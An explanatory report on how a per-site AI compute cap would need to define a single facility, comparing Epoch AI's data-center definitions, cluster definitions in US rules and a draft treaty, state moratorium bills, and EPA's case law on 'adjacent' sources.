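# Where one AI facility ends and the next begins: drawing site boundaries for a per-site compute cap

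## What does a per-site compute cap limit?

A per-site compute cap is a legal limit on how much AI computing capacity one facility may have. No such cap appears to be in force anywhere. The idea is based on the fact that developers train and run their most capable models on very large numbers of specialized chips and concentrate many of those chips at a few very large sites. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks these sites using satellite imagery, observes that more capacity at a single site makes it easier to train more capable models.

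The difficulty is defining "facility". Companies build data centers in phases, next door to rivals, and often on leased land, and some now link distant sites by fiber. A cap's limit is meaningless until its drafters decide which buildings to count together.

### Chips, halls and megawatts

An AI chip is a processor specialized for the large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks need. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, but Google and Amazon also design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium respectively. Technicians mount chips in servers and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center.

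A data hall is a room or a whole building filled with racks. A campus is several buildings on one tract of land or on neighboring tracts. Stargate Abilene in Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, has eight buildings. A state filing cited in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists four data halls among the work planned there.

Electric power is the usual measure of a site's size, partly because outsiders can estimate it, but the figure depends on which equipment is counted. Epoch AI estimates that a server draws about 1.53 times as much power as the GPUs inside it, all the computing equipment together draws about 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the whole site, with cooling, lighting and electrical losses, draws about 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. The whole site therefore draws about 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs, so a campus that draws 1,000 MW in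 total has about 410 MW for the GPUs.

Two of these layers matter for a cap. IT power is the capacity that serves the computing equipment alone, and facility power is IT power plus cooling and other overhead. The ratio of facility power to IT power varies by operator. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless there is evidence for another figure. On those assumptions, a cap of 1,000 MW of facility power would allow a big cloud company about 830 MW of computing equipment and any other operator about 710 MW.

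### Counting in H100-equivalents

Megawatts do not measure computing, because newer chips do more work with each watt. Analysts therefore convert different chips into a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips at a site by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, then divides by the H100's own peak:

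H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch puts Abilene at 2.02 × 10²¹ operations per second, which comes to about 1.02 million H100e.

"8-bit" refers to the length of the numbers a chip processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and an H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch chose 8-bit because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use it. The choice makes no difference for any chip that also doubles its speed at 8-bit, because the doubling cancels out.

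A cap in H100-equivalents has to name its number format, because the choice changes the count for chips whose ratio of 8-bit to 16-bit speed differs from the H100's. A hall with 100,000 hypothetical chips that matched the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but ran no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit would hold 100,000 H100e on a 16-bit count and 50,000 on an 8-bit count. The exact wording would also matter for some real chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers, as Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* points out, but Epoch's formula also accepts 8-bit integers. A statute that specified "8-bit floating point" could thus give a lower total for a Huawei hall than one that specified "8-bit". Four-bit arithmetic may raise the same issue. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated how chip exports to China would affect the balance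 of computing power, and its estimates depend partly on how widely developers adopt four-bit arithmetic.

### The largest sites in late November 2026

Epoch AI gives these figures for the five largest AI data centers it tracks. The last column divides computing capacity by IT power.

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100e (8-bit) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
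| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

A cap of 1 GW of IT power would limit New Carlisle but not Abilene, while a cap of one million H100e would limit Abilene but not New Carlisle, because the sites use different hardware. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running at New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts the first group of buildings there, which houses those chips, as 300,000 H100e.

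The choice of unit also affects how strict a cap remains over time. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* gives ten months as the doubling time for power. If both trends held, computing capacity per megawatt at the leading site would double about every two years, and a fixed cap in megawatts would allow twice as much computing capacity over the same period.

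These figures are all estimates. Epoch estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives New Carlisle a range of about 740 to 1,450 MW. The figures also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, with data from 6 November, ranks Colossus 2 second at 946 MW and projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW in 2028. A regulator could not enforce a 1 GW limit using satellite estimates alone; it would need meter readings or declarations from the operators.

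### Epoch's working definition

Every row in the table depends on a decision about where a site ends. Epoch AI counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are near each other, share a hardware owner or a facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings don't have to share a network, and a data center can be a single building or a large campus.

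The rule of thumb affects how data centers in Texas are counted. A second Stargate site is under construction there, 20 km from the first. The two share a chip owner and a user, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* treats the second as a separate data center, with a planned capacity of 1,400 MW.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) states the database's aim, which is to help the public, researchers, policymakers and investors understand the scale of construction. Loose wording is adequate for that purpose because an analyst can use judgment on an odd case and correct a wrong call in the spreadsheet. Nobody rearranges a campus to change its place in Epoch's ranking. Under a cap, a company close to the limit would gain by putting its next hall 11 km away or by selling the chips in one hall to an affiliate, and its lawyers would argue about what "near" means.

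The phrase "hardware owner or facility operator" would also cause trouble, because the owner and the operator can define different groups of buildings. The data center company QTS built the Fairwater Atlanta campus, and Microsoft is the tenant. Two more buildings are under construction there, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* leaves them out of its projected total because Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will be the tenant. If QTS operates every building on the campus, a count by operator would include those two immediately.

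Ownership is also hard to establish from outside. According to Epoch AI, the database listed a chip owner for 86 of 96 sites and a user for 71, and some of these entries were only speculation. A regulator that could demand records would do better, but only if the law specified whether it meant the owner of the land, the building or the chips.

Other counts show how much a definition depends on its use. Epoch AI built its older database of GPU clusters to study supercomputers, and that database has a narrower boundary, requiring a continuous campus "without significant physical separation". The industry directory Data Center Map counts locations and facilities separately (*About our Data*), so one campus can be a single location and several facilities.

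### What a cap could be for

A legislature could want a cap for at least three reasons, which lead to different site boundaries: to limit the largest single training run, to limit the computing capacity one actor controls, or to keep sites easy to detect and inspect.

Training, the long computation that produces a model, requires chips to exchange results continually. A cap meant to limit the largest training run should therefore treat chips joined by a fast network as one site. Two halls in different states would count as one site if enough fiber connected them. Without a fast link, even halls on the same lot would count separately.

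Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes the Atlanta site as already connected to the Wisconsin site and to older AI supercomputers in a "planet-scale AI superfactory". The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025) quotes Microsoft's Mark Russinovich as saying that training now needs "not just one data center, not two, but multiples of that".

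Epoch AI had guessed that training within a single site would remain the norm for about two years, because the largest sites were growing fast enough and links between sites add points of failure. It was not confident in this guess, because spreading a run across several sites lets a company use spare power. The more companies train across sites, as Microsoft describes, the less a per-site cap will limit training runs. A per-site cap can also be stricter than intended. Epoch AI cautions that one site may host many jobs for several users at once, in which case the site's total capacity overstates the largest run there.

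A cap on how much computing capacity one actor controls needs a boundary based on ownership and contracts, and distance hardly matters. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic's model was running on a million Amazon chips in a project spread over three states. Five companies owned 71% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025.

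The company using AI chips may not own them, so Epoch AI followed its data on owners with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). SpaceXAI owns the chips at the older Memphis site, but Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to take all of the capacity, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 276,000 H100e. Together with New Carlisle, that gives Anthropic about 1.09 million H100e at two sites with different owners, more than all of Abilene. A per-site cap is a weak way to limit one company's total compute, wherever the boundary runs, because a company can hold twenty sites just under the limit. A per-company cap would limit that total directly.

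Detection and inspection depend on what an outsider can see and walk through, so the natural boundary for both is the physical campus, regardless of who owns the data halls. Large sites are easy to spot. Epoch AI finds them by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, then traces their outlines along the edge of the cleared land rather than exact property lines. By that method, the Abilene site covers about 3.5 square kilometers.

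A cap could help inspectors by keeping each site small enough to check and by limiting how much capacity one undeclared site could add. But a low cap could also make their work harder by pushing capacity into smaller sites, since Epoch says it most easily misses data centers under 100 MW. Even large sites can lack the usual signs. New Carlisle, the second largest by power, has none of the external cooling equipment that Epoch looks for elsewhere.

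### Ten buildings under a 1 GW cap

A hypothetical case shows how much depends on the boundary. Ten buildings stand on one tract of land, each with 150 MW of facility power, and the law caps facility power at 1 GW per facility. Company A owns six buildings and Company B owns four. The building size is realistic, since Epoch settled on about 147 MW for each building at Abilene.

- **By building**, there are ten facilities of 150 MW. All are legal, and so would be a hundred more.
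- **By owner**, A has 900 MW and B has 600 MW. Both are legal.
- **By campus**, there is one facility of 1,500 MW. It is 500 MW over the limit, and only six of the ten buildings could run.

Small changes can alter these results. If A buys one building from B, A's total rises to 1,050 MW and exceeds the cap, even though no chips have moved. Selling the building back brings A under the cap again. If A instead rents all of B's halls, A controls the full 1,500 MW, but the count by owner doesn't change. The results also depend on the unit: if the cap were 1 GW of IT power, each building would count as about 107 MW at Epoch's ratio of 1.4, and the campus could run nine buildings instead of six.

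A boundary test can go wrong by including too much in one facility or too little. If it includes too much, companies have to answer for chips they don't control. For example, Epoch found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the Ohio business park where it was studying Meta's Prometheus. If the whole park counted as one facility, the first company to build there could use up the allowance and shut out the others.

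Counting too little lets a company split one project into parts that each fall under the cap, so the cap no longer limits the project's total compute. Whether a count is wrong depends on what the count is for. The campus total of 1,500 MW is too high for a limit on training runs if A and B are rivals with separate networks, but it is the right figure for an inspector who has to cover the whole tract.

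A company that loses capacity because of a neighbor's chips will appeal, which alerts the regulator to the mistake, but a company that gains from a mistaken split has no reason to report it. Since builders choose their own layouts, others can copy a layout that works.

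## How have AI rules defined a single cluster?

Nobody has yet had to draw a boundary for a compute cap, but drafters have grouped chips and buildings for other purposes. A 2023 US executive order did so to decide which clusters companies had to report, a 2025 draft treaty to decide which chips inspectors would monitor, and moratorium bills from 2026 to decide which construction must stop. The order and the treaty define a "cluster" mostly by the network connecting the machines, while the bills define a "data center" mostly by land and ownership.

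### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report the cluster's location and total computing power.

Commerce was supposed to write the technical conditions itself. Until it did, an interim definition applied, which appears in the Federal Register (2023). A cluster had to meet three conditions:

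1. The machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
2. Data center networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them "transitively".
3. Together they have a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The size condition is the easiest to apply. Its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second equals about 50,500 H100e when counting 8-bit operations, or about 101,000 when counting 16-bit operations. The order doesn't specify a number format, though "theoretical maximum" suggests the fastest one the chips support. Stargate Abilene's 8-bit capacity is about twenty times the threshold.

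"Transitively" means that connections carry over along a chain. If machine 1 has a fast link to machine 2, and machine 2 has one to machine 3, all three belong to one set, even though machines 1 and 3 have no direct link. An inspector could find the clusters by drawing a line between every two machines with a link above 100 Gbit/s. Each group of machines that the lines join is one cluster.

The word matters because machines in a large hall mostly reach each other through switches, not direct cables. Without it, a company could argue that most pairs of machines in the hall were not connected. But it also means that plugging in one fast cable between two big groups of machines merges them into one cluster, and unplugging it separates them again, even if the cable is far too slow for the groups to train a model together.

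It is also unclear whether the 100 Gbit/s threshold applies to each cable or to the combined capacity of all the cables between two machines. Ten cables of 100 Gbit/s each carry 1,000 Gbit/s in total, so they would exceed the threshold only if it applies to the combined capacity.

The order's biggest gap is the term "single datacenter". Its long list of definitions includes "floating-point operation" and even "omics", but not "datacenter" or "co-located". A datacenter could be one building or a whole campus, and "physically co-located" doesn't settle which, since machines in a single datacenter are in the same place by any reading. "Co-located" can also confuse people in the industry, where "colocation" usually means renting space in someone else's data center.

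The definition also does not mention ownership. If two companies each owned half of a connected set of machines, the set could pass the threshold even though neither company possessed all of it. The order does not specify who would report in that case.

These gaps were tolerable in a reporting rule because a company unsure whether it had one cluster or two could do some extra paperwork and file a report anyway. Under a cap, the answer could determine whether the company may switch on a building.

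### Commerce drops the location condition

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" and drops the earlier requirement that they be in a single datacenter.

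The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second and clarified that companies should count "without sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and it doubles the speeds Nvidia advertises. A company that used the higher figure would reach the threshold with half as many chips. The proposal also specifies that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. Both details would be useful in a cap.

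The bureau gave no reason for dropping the location condition. Without it, a cluster can extend over several sites if the links between them are fast enough. The higher bandwidth threshold, however, narrows the definition. Machines connected at 200 Gbit/s would have formed a cluster under the executive order but not under the proposal.

Location may still matter because the proposal does not define "data center networking". If the phrase means the kind of equipment that data centers use, a fiber line between two cities could qualify. If it means the network inside a data center, a long-distance line doesn't qualify, and a regulator again has to decide where one data center ends. The bureau's own explanation of the rule adds to the ambiguity by using only "networking", without "data center". The proposal's separate definition of a "large-scale computing cluster" doesn't resolve this, since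 it refers back to the same thresholds.

The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, so it could probably have resolved unusual cases by asking the company involved. It does not appear to have finalized the rule before the revocation removed the basis for it.

California legislators took a similar approach in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The definition of a "computing cluster" in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* keeps the executive order's thresholds of 100 Gbit/s and 10²⁰ operations per second but drops its location condition. Like the order, it does not explain "data center networking".

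### The draft treaty's covered chip cluster

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argues that governments should halt progress toward superintelligent AI until it is safe to continue. Its researchers have drafted a treaty to do this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the term "covered chip cluster" for a group of AI chips with more than 16 H100e of computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 GB). Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

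- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate servers adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They work together on the same jobs over a network.

The executive order required both a shared location and a fast network, while under this definition either is enough. Adding up the bandwidth also resolves the problem of the ten cables, and the condition on joint work covers chips that cooperate over a slow link.

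The threshold of 16 H100e triggers monitoring. Governments would have to place every covered cluster in a declared facility open to inspection, but that facility could hold any number of chips. The draft would also allow the treaty's technical body to order a country to consolidate its chips into fewer facilities, because that makes them easier to monitor. A per-site cap would instead spread chips across more facilities. The draft limits the size of training runs directly by banning new runs above 10²⁴ operations.

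Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100e partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training. They chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers, but low enough to make it hard to split training across many small groups of chips that each escape monitoring.

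The memory limit serves the same purpose. A version of the definition on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, counts only computing capacity. The difference matters for chips such as Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory instead of 80. Ten H200s would exceed the memory limit but not the capacity limit.

The draft does not define "physically co-located", but in one of its examples, three servers with eight H100s each, "residing in the same building", make a covered cluster. The example does not mention any link between the servers, so sharing a building is enough. It is unclear whether two buildings on one campus are also co-located.

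The definition also has a drafting problem. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, but the three conditions define only "networked cluster". Read literally, it would require monitoring 17 H100s in 17 different cities, since they are a "set of AI chips". That can't be the intention, because the draft elsewhere allows small stocks of chips to go unmonitored as long as nobody combines or networks them.

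A definition this broad does little harm in monitoring, because inclusion leads only to an inspection. It would need changes to work for a cap. If customers of two rival cloud companies moved data between the two companies' clouds at 30 Gbit/s, the companies would arguably have one cluster, and each would use up the other's allowance.

The draft's rules against evasion would transfer well to a per-site cap. They forbid governments to break up or reassign chips so that a covered cluster no longer meets the definition, and they forbid rotating small stocks among sites to defeat monitoring. The cluster definitions in the executive order and the Commerce proposal include no such rules, so a company could avoid reporting by rearranging its network.

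### How moratorium bills group buildings

State legislators have been more concerned with electricity, water and noise than with training runs. Fifteen states had bills to pause approvals of new data centers in the 2025–26 session, according to a count cited in a North Dakota Legislature briefing. Most of these bills have not become law. In April 2026, Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium on data centers above 20 MW, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*.

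The most detailed grouping rule is in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centers until Congress passed a list of protections. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, called the bill unlikely to advance at the time.

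One definition counts all buildings and equipment as one data center if they are on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", and if the same entity, or entities under common control, own or operate them. The data center counts as an AI data center if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", or if it exceeds 20 MW and has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kW each.

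This definition is much closer to what a cap needs than "single datacenter", because several buildings can count as one facility and affiliates count together. But the bill gives no distance for "adjacent", and "otherwise connected" could refer to a road, a power line or a fiber cable. If fiber is enough, two sites in different states could count as one data center.

New York came closer to enacting a definition. In June 2026, its legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for large data centers, and Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* on 2 December that the bill was on its way to the governor. In the New York State Senate text, a data center can be a "combination of facilities under common ownership or control at the same site" with a peak demand of at least 1 MW, and a large data center is one with at least 20 MW.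 The definition therefore combines buildings only if they are at "the same site", and it has no wording like the federal bill's "adjacent" or "otherwise connected".

In the meantime, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an order in July that pauses certain permits at a higher threshold. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) says the order covers facilities that meet an energy-consumption threshold of 50 MW, and mentions no rule for adding buildings together. The developer DataBank's lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal that the second phase of its project, at 15 MW, was below the threshold, and that both phases together were below it too. Since the project was below the threshold either way, nobody had to decide which count was right.

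Grid regulation offers a simpler approach. As Nixon Peabody's *Data center siting strategies* (2026) explains, the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid has created a registration class for large computing loads. It covers users with at least 20 MW of combined capacity at a single high-voltage connection point and at least 1 MW of computing equipment. A utility knows what is behind each connection, so the count is easy to verify. But a campus with two connections would count as two loads, so a developer could request a second connection to split the campus's count.

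Some thresholds give companies a reason to combine facilities rather than split them. The Trump administration's 2025 order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a qualifying project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI. A developer with three 40 MW halls would want them counted as one facility to qualify under that order, but as three to stay below the 50 MW threshold in Governor Hochul's.

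### Three halls under each definition

Suppose a company plans three identical halls. Halls A and B will share a campus and a grid connection, and hall C will be 40 km away with its own grid connection. Each hall will hold 40,000 H100e on the 8-bit count, or 0.79 × 10²⁰ operations per second. With recent chips and typical overhead, each will draw about 47 MW of facility power. Links of 400 Gbit/s will connect the machines inside each hall, hall A to hall B, and hall B to hall C by fiber. Hall A will connect to hall C only through hall B.

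| Text | Halls counted together | Combined size | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, if a datacenter is a building | None | 0.79 × 10²⁰ each | 10²⁰ | No report |
| Executive order, if a datacenter is a campus | A and B | 1.58 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | Report on A and B |
| Commerce proposal or SB 1047, if long-distance fiber counts | A, B and C | 2.37 × 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | One cluster, over the threshold |
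| Draft treaty | A, B and C | 120,000 H100e | 16 H100e | Monitoring of all three |
| Senate bill, if fiber doesn't make sites "connected" | A and B | 94 MW | 20 MW | All three halted, C on its own |
| Senate bill, if fiber does | A, B and C | 141 MW | 20 MW | All three halted |
| New York bill | A and B | 94 MW | 20 MW | Permits paused for all three, C on its own |
| New York order | Unclear | 47 or 94 MW | 50 MW | Depends on whether A and B add up |
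| Grid registration | A and B | 94 MW | 20 MW | Both connections qualify |

If long-distance fiber does not count as data center networking, hall C is not part of the Commerce and California clusters. Halls A and B then remain in one cluster only if the cables between two buildings on a campus do count.

Grouping halls into one site makes no difference under the draft treaty and the rules with a 20 MW threshold, because each hall is over the limit by itself. A moratorium bill can therefore use vague words such as "adjacent" without changing the result for most large projects. Grouping decides the result only where the threshold is larger than one hall and smaller than the whole project, as in the executive order and the New York order. A cap on very large sites would usually have a threshold in that range, since companies build such sites out of many halls.

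Ownership matters under the Senate bill and the New York bill but not under the cluster definitions. If the company sold hall B to an unrelated rival that took over its operation and left all the cables in place, halls A and B would become separate data centers under both bills. The cluster definitions would give the same result as before the sale, because the machines and their links would be the same.

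Now suppose the company keeps all three halls and a law caps each facility at 100,000 H100e. Halls A and B together have 80,000, so the project is legal under the New York bill's definition and under either reading of the executive order's. All three halls together have 120,000, which is over the cap if the law uses the Commerce definition and counts long-distance fiber. But the company could comply by slowing the link to hall C from 400 to 300 Gbit/s, because the definition covers only links "greater than" 300. Under the draft treaty's definition, it would have to cut the total bandwidth to 25 Gbit/s and stop using hall C for joint work with the other two.

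## How close must two buildings be to count as one?

The Senate's moratorium bill groups "contiguous" and "adjacent" sites without giving a distance. US air pollution regulators have used the same two words since the 1970s and have never settled how close sites must be to count as "adjacent". Their experience is useful for a compute cap because they also apply thresholds to a "source" and have to decide where one source ends.

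A plant that could emit more than a set amount of a pollutant each year, often 100 tons, is a "major" source. It needs an operating permit, and a company that wants to build or expand one usually has to pass a review first and install strict pollution controls. Two neighboring plants that could each emit 60 tons exceed a 100-ton threshold only if they count as one source. Data centers come under these rules mainly because of their backup diesel generators.

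### The three-part test

In the late 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grouped almost any equipment into a single source if it had one owner and stood on contiguous or adjacent properties. Industry groups challenged this, and in *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979) a federal appeals court in Washington told the agency to rewrite its definition. The EPA memo *Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019) reports that the court held that contiguous units with a common owner count as one source only if they also fit one of four terms in the Clean Air Act: "building", "structure", "facility" or "installation".

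EPA replied with a rule in 1980 that is still the basis of the law. Polluting activities count as one source if they meet all three of these conditions:

1. They belong to the same industrial grouping, which means that the first two digits of their standard industry codes match.
2. They are on one or more contiguous or adjacent properties.
3. The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

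The agency wanted the result to approximate the "common sense notion of a plant". It considered using only proximity and control, but concluded that they would often group activities that people usually consider separate. It also considered asking whether the activities depended on each other, but decided that this would be too subjective and would require "numerous, fine-grained analyses". The industry code was a simpler substitute.

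That substitute would do little for a compute cap. AI data halls would presumably all have the same code, so requiring a shared code would almost never separate two of them. A cap that copied the three-part test would in practice rely on proximity and control alone, the combination EPA rejected as too broad.

"Contiguous" means that the properties touch, but "adjacent" is harder to define. The New Mexico Environment Department's *Single Source Determination Guidance* (2017) defines it as "nearby" and adds that two sites can be adjacent even if a road, river or railroad separates them. In 1980 EPA said it could not yet give a distance at which activities become separate, only that it did not intend to treat activities many miles apart along a pipeline or power line as one source.

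### Can a railroad make two plants adjacent?

General Motors raised the question a year later. The company made car bodies at one plant in Lansing, Michigan, and trucked them to an Oldsmobile plant about 4,500 feet (1.4 km) away, where workers put them on frames and attached the fenders and hoods. It painted parts at both plants and wanted to do all the painting at one. EPA had just proposed a definition that would let a company avoid federal review by offsetting more painting in one part of a source with less in another, so General Motors wanted the two plants to count as one source.

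EPA's regional office agreed, calling the Lansing plants "functionally equivalent to a source". A railroad spur served only those two plants, and General Motors planned to carry unpainted parts along it. Elsewhere in Michigan, plants that built cars in the same two steps shared a roof or a conveyor. Reich (1981), in *PSD Definition of Source*, approved the decision for headquarters, accepting that the plants were adjacent because of their "unique set-up".

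A company under a compute cap would rarely ask for its sites to be counted as one. Each facility gets its own allowance, so merging two would reduce the company's capacity, and companies would nearly always push for splitting instead. An exception might arise if, say, the law exempted existing sites and a new hall could share the exemption. In air permitting, companies sometimes gain from a broad definition and sometimes from a narrow one, and Idsal discourages those that benefited from counting as one source from later asking to be split.

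After the Lansing plants, EPA judged many other cases by how the operations worked together. *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. EPA* (2012), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, lists a number of them. The table includes some of these and one more from EPA's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2015).

| Year | Operations | Distance (miles) | EPA's answer |
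|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Two Shell facilities joined by a pipeline | 1.8 | One source |
| 1981 | General Motors plants | 0.85 | One source |
| 1997 | Pump station and minerals plant on opposite sides of a lake | 21.5 | One source |
| 1998 | Two steel mill sites | 3.7 | One source |
| 1999 | Two gasoline terminals | 0.9 | Two sources |
| 2009 | Two Alcoa aluminum smelters | 3.4 | One source |
| 2010 | Two Minnesota facilities with daily deliveries between them | 3 | One source |

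By 1999, EPA's reading of "adjacent" had little to do with distance. The General Motors plants and the gasoline terminals were almost the same distance apart, but EPA counted only the plants as one source, because the terminals did not depend on each other. In another 1999 case, EPA wrote that even 35 to 40 miles did not by itself prevent a mine and a processing plant from being one source, since a pipeline joined them.

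The approach also took a lot of work. EPA's *Single Source Determination* index, which may be incomplete, lists more than 50 memos and letters written since 1979 on what counts as one source.

### Summit Petroleum's hundred wells

Summit Petroleum owned a plant in Michigan that removed hydrogen sulfide from natural gas, about 100 wells that supplied the plant, and the pipelines that joined them. The wells were spread over 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and Summit did not own the land in between. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons of pollutants a year. Adding any one of the wells would bring their combined sulfur dioxide emissions to more than 100 tons.

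Summit and the state asked EPA for a ruling in January 2005. While they waited, EPA issued a 2007 memo telling regulators to look mainly at proximity in oil and gas cases, then withdrew that advice in a 2009 memo. In its final ruling in October 2010, EPA decided that the plant and wells were a single source because they worked together to make one product.

On the same day, EPA declined to group a set of BP wells with two BP compressor stations. Gas from those wells could also go to other stations, and BP's stations took gas from other companies, so neither depended exclusively on the other. Summit went to court over EPA's decision to group its sites, and the environmental group WildEarth Guardians challenged the BP decision.

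EPA argued in the Summit case that a distance can be judged near or far only for a given purpose. It said a mile is close for someone driving between two properties but not for someone throwing a softball from one to the other. On this view, a regulator has to know what two sites do for each other before deciding whether they are close enough to be adjacent.

The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument by two votes to one in August 2012. The majority accepted that context matters to some extent, since two states can be adjacent on the scale of a country and two houses on the scale of a neighborhood. But it held that adjacency is still a physical question. A working relationship shows that an activity is possible across a distance, but does not change the distance. The majority gave no weight to EPA's long practice, because "a longstanding error is still an error". It also pointed out that EPA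 had considered and rejected a functional test in 1980, and was now reading into "adjacent" what it had refused to add as a separate condition.

Judge Karen Nelson Moore dissented because she thought the majority had misunderstood EPA's position, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Vacates EPA's Determination Over Agency's Interpretation of Adjacent*. In her view, the agency used the relationship between sites only to decide whether they were close enough, since the word "adjacent" doesn't specify a distance. She also thought EPA's experience with how industries affect air quality deserved deference.

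The dissent has a point about the word "adjacent", since the majority did not say how close the sites had to be either. It sent the case back to EPA to decide whether they were physically near each other. A physical test might not have helped Summit, because the nearest well was 500 feet from the plant and one well was enough to put the plant over the threshold.

### EPA keeps only physical proximity

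At first, EPA followed the ruling only in the states the Sixth Circuit covers. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington struck down that arrangement because EPA's own regulations required consistent treatment across the country. The court did not decide what "adjacent" means. According to EPA, the judges indicated that the agency could have avoided the conflict by changing its definition of a source to require considering functional links.

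In the 2019 memo, Idsal instead announced that for every industry except oil and gas, EPA would treat properties that do not touch as adjacent only if they are "nearby, side-by-side, or neighboring". It would no longer consider functional links. The memo gives three main reasons: dictionaries define "adjacent" by distance, EPA had deliberately left function out of the 1980 rule, and decades of functional analysis had produced the unclear and laborious decisions that EPA had predicted.

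Idsal did not set a distance, because what counts as near may vary by industry. The memo does not bind states that run their own approved permit programs, so a state can still consider functional links. The memo remains EPA's current guidance, and *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, an EPA page last updated in October 2026, lists it among the documents for developers.

Only some of this reasoning applies to a compute cap. The argument from dictionaries does not, because whoever writes a cap can explicitly include a functional test. The Summit ruling is a reason to make that test a separate condition, since a court may refuse to read it into "adjacent".

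The workload argument applies better to a compute cap. State and industry commenters told EPA that functional tests are subjective and add layers of analysis. Some noted that in two oil and gas cases the agency spent years on the analysis, went through litigation and ended up not grouping the sites. A cap would probably affect far fewer sites than air permitting does, so a regulator could do more work on each one. But delay would also cost more if a billion-dollar hall had to stand idle during the dispute.

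Distance is a reasonable way to draw site boundaries for air permits, because people who live near two plants breathe the emissions of both, even if the plants don't share a production line. Distance would also work for a compute cap meant to help inspectors, but not for one meant to limit training runs.

### A quarter of a mile for oil and gas

EPA wrote a separate rule for oil and gas because wells, unlike refineries, have no obvious boundary. They are often unfenced and on land the operator doesn't own. EPA first proposed to group all commonly controlled equipment within a quarter of a mile (about 400 meters), which it believed was the practice in several producing states. Some of those states replied that EPA had misread their rules, and that they used a quarter of a mile only as an outer limit, within which they still checked whether the equipment made up one plant.

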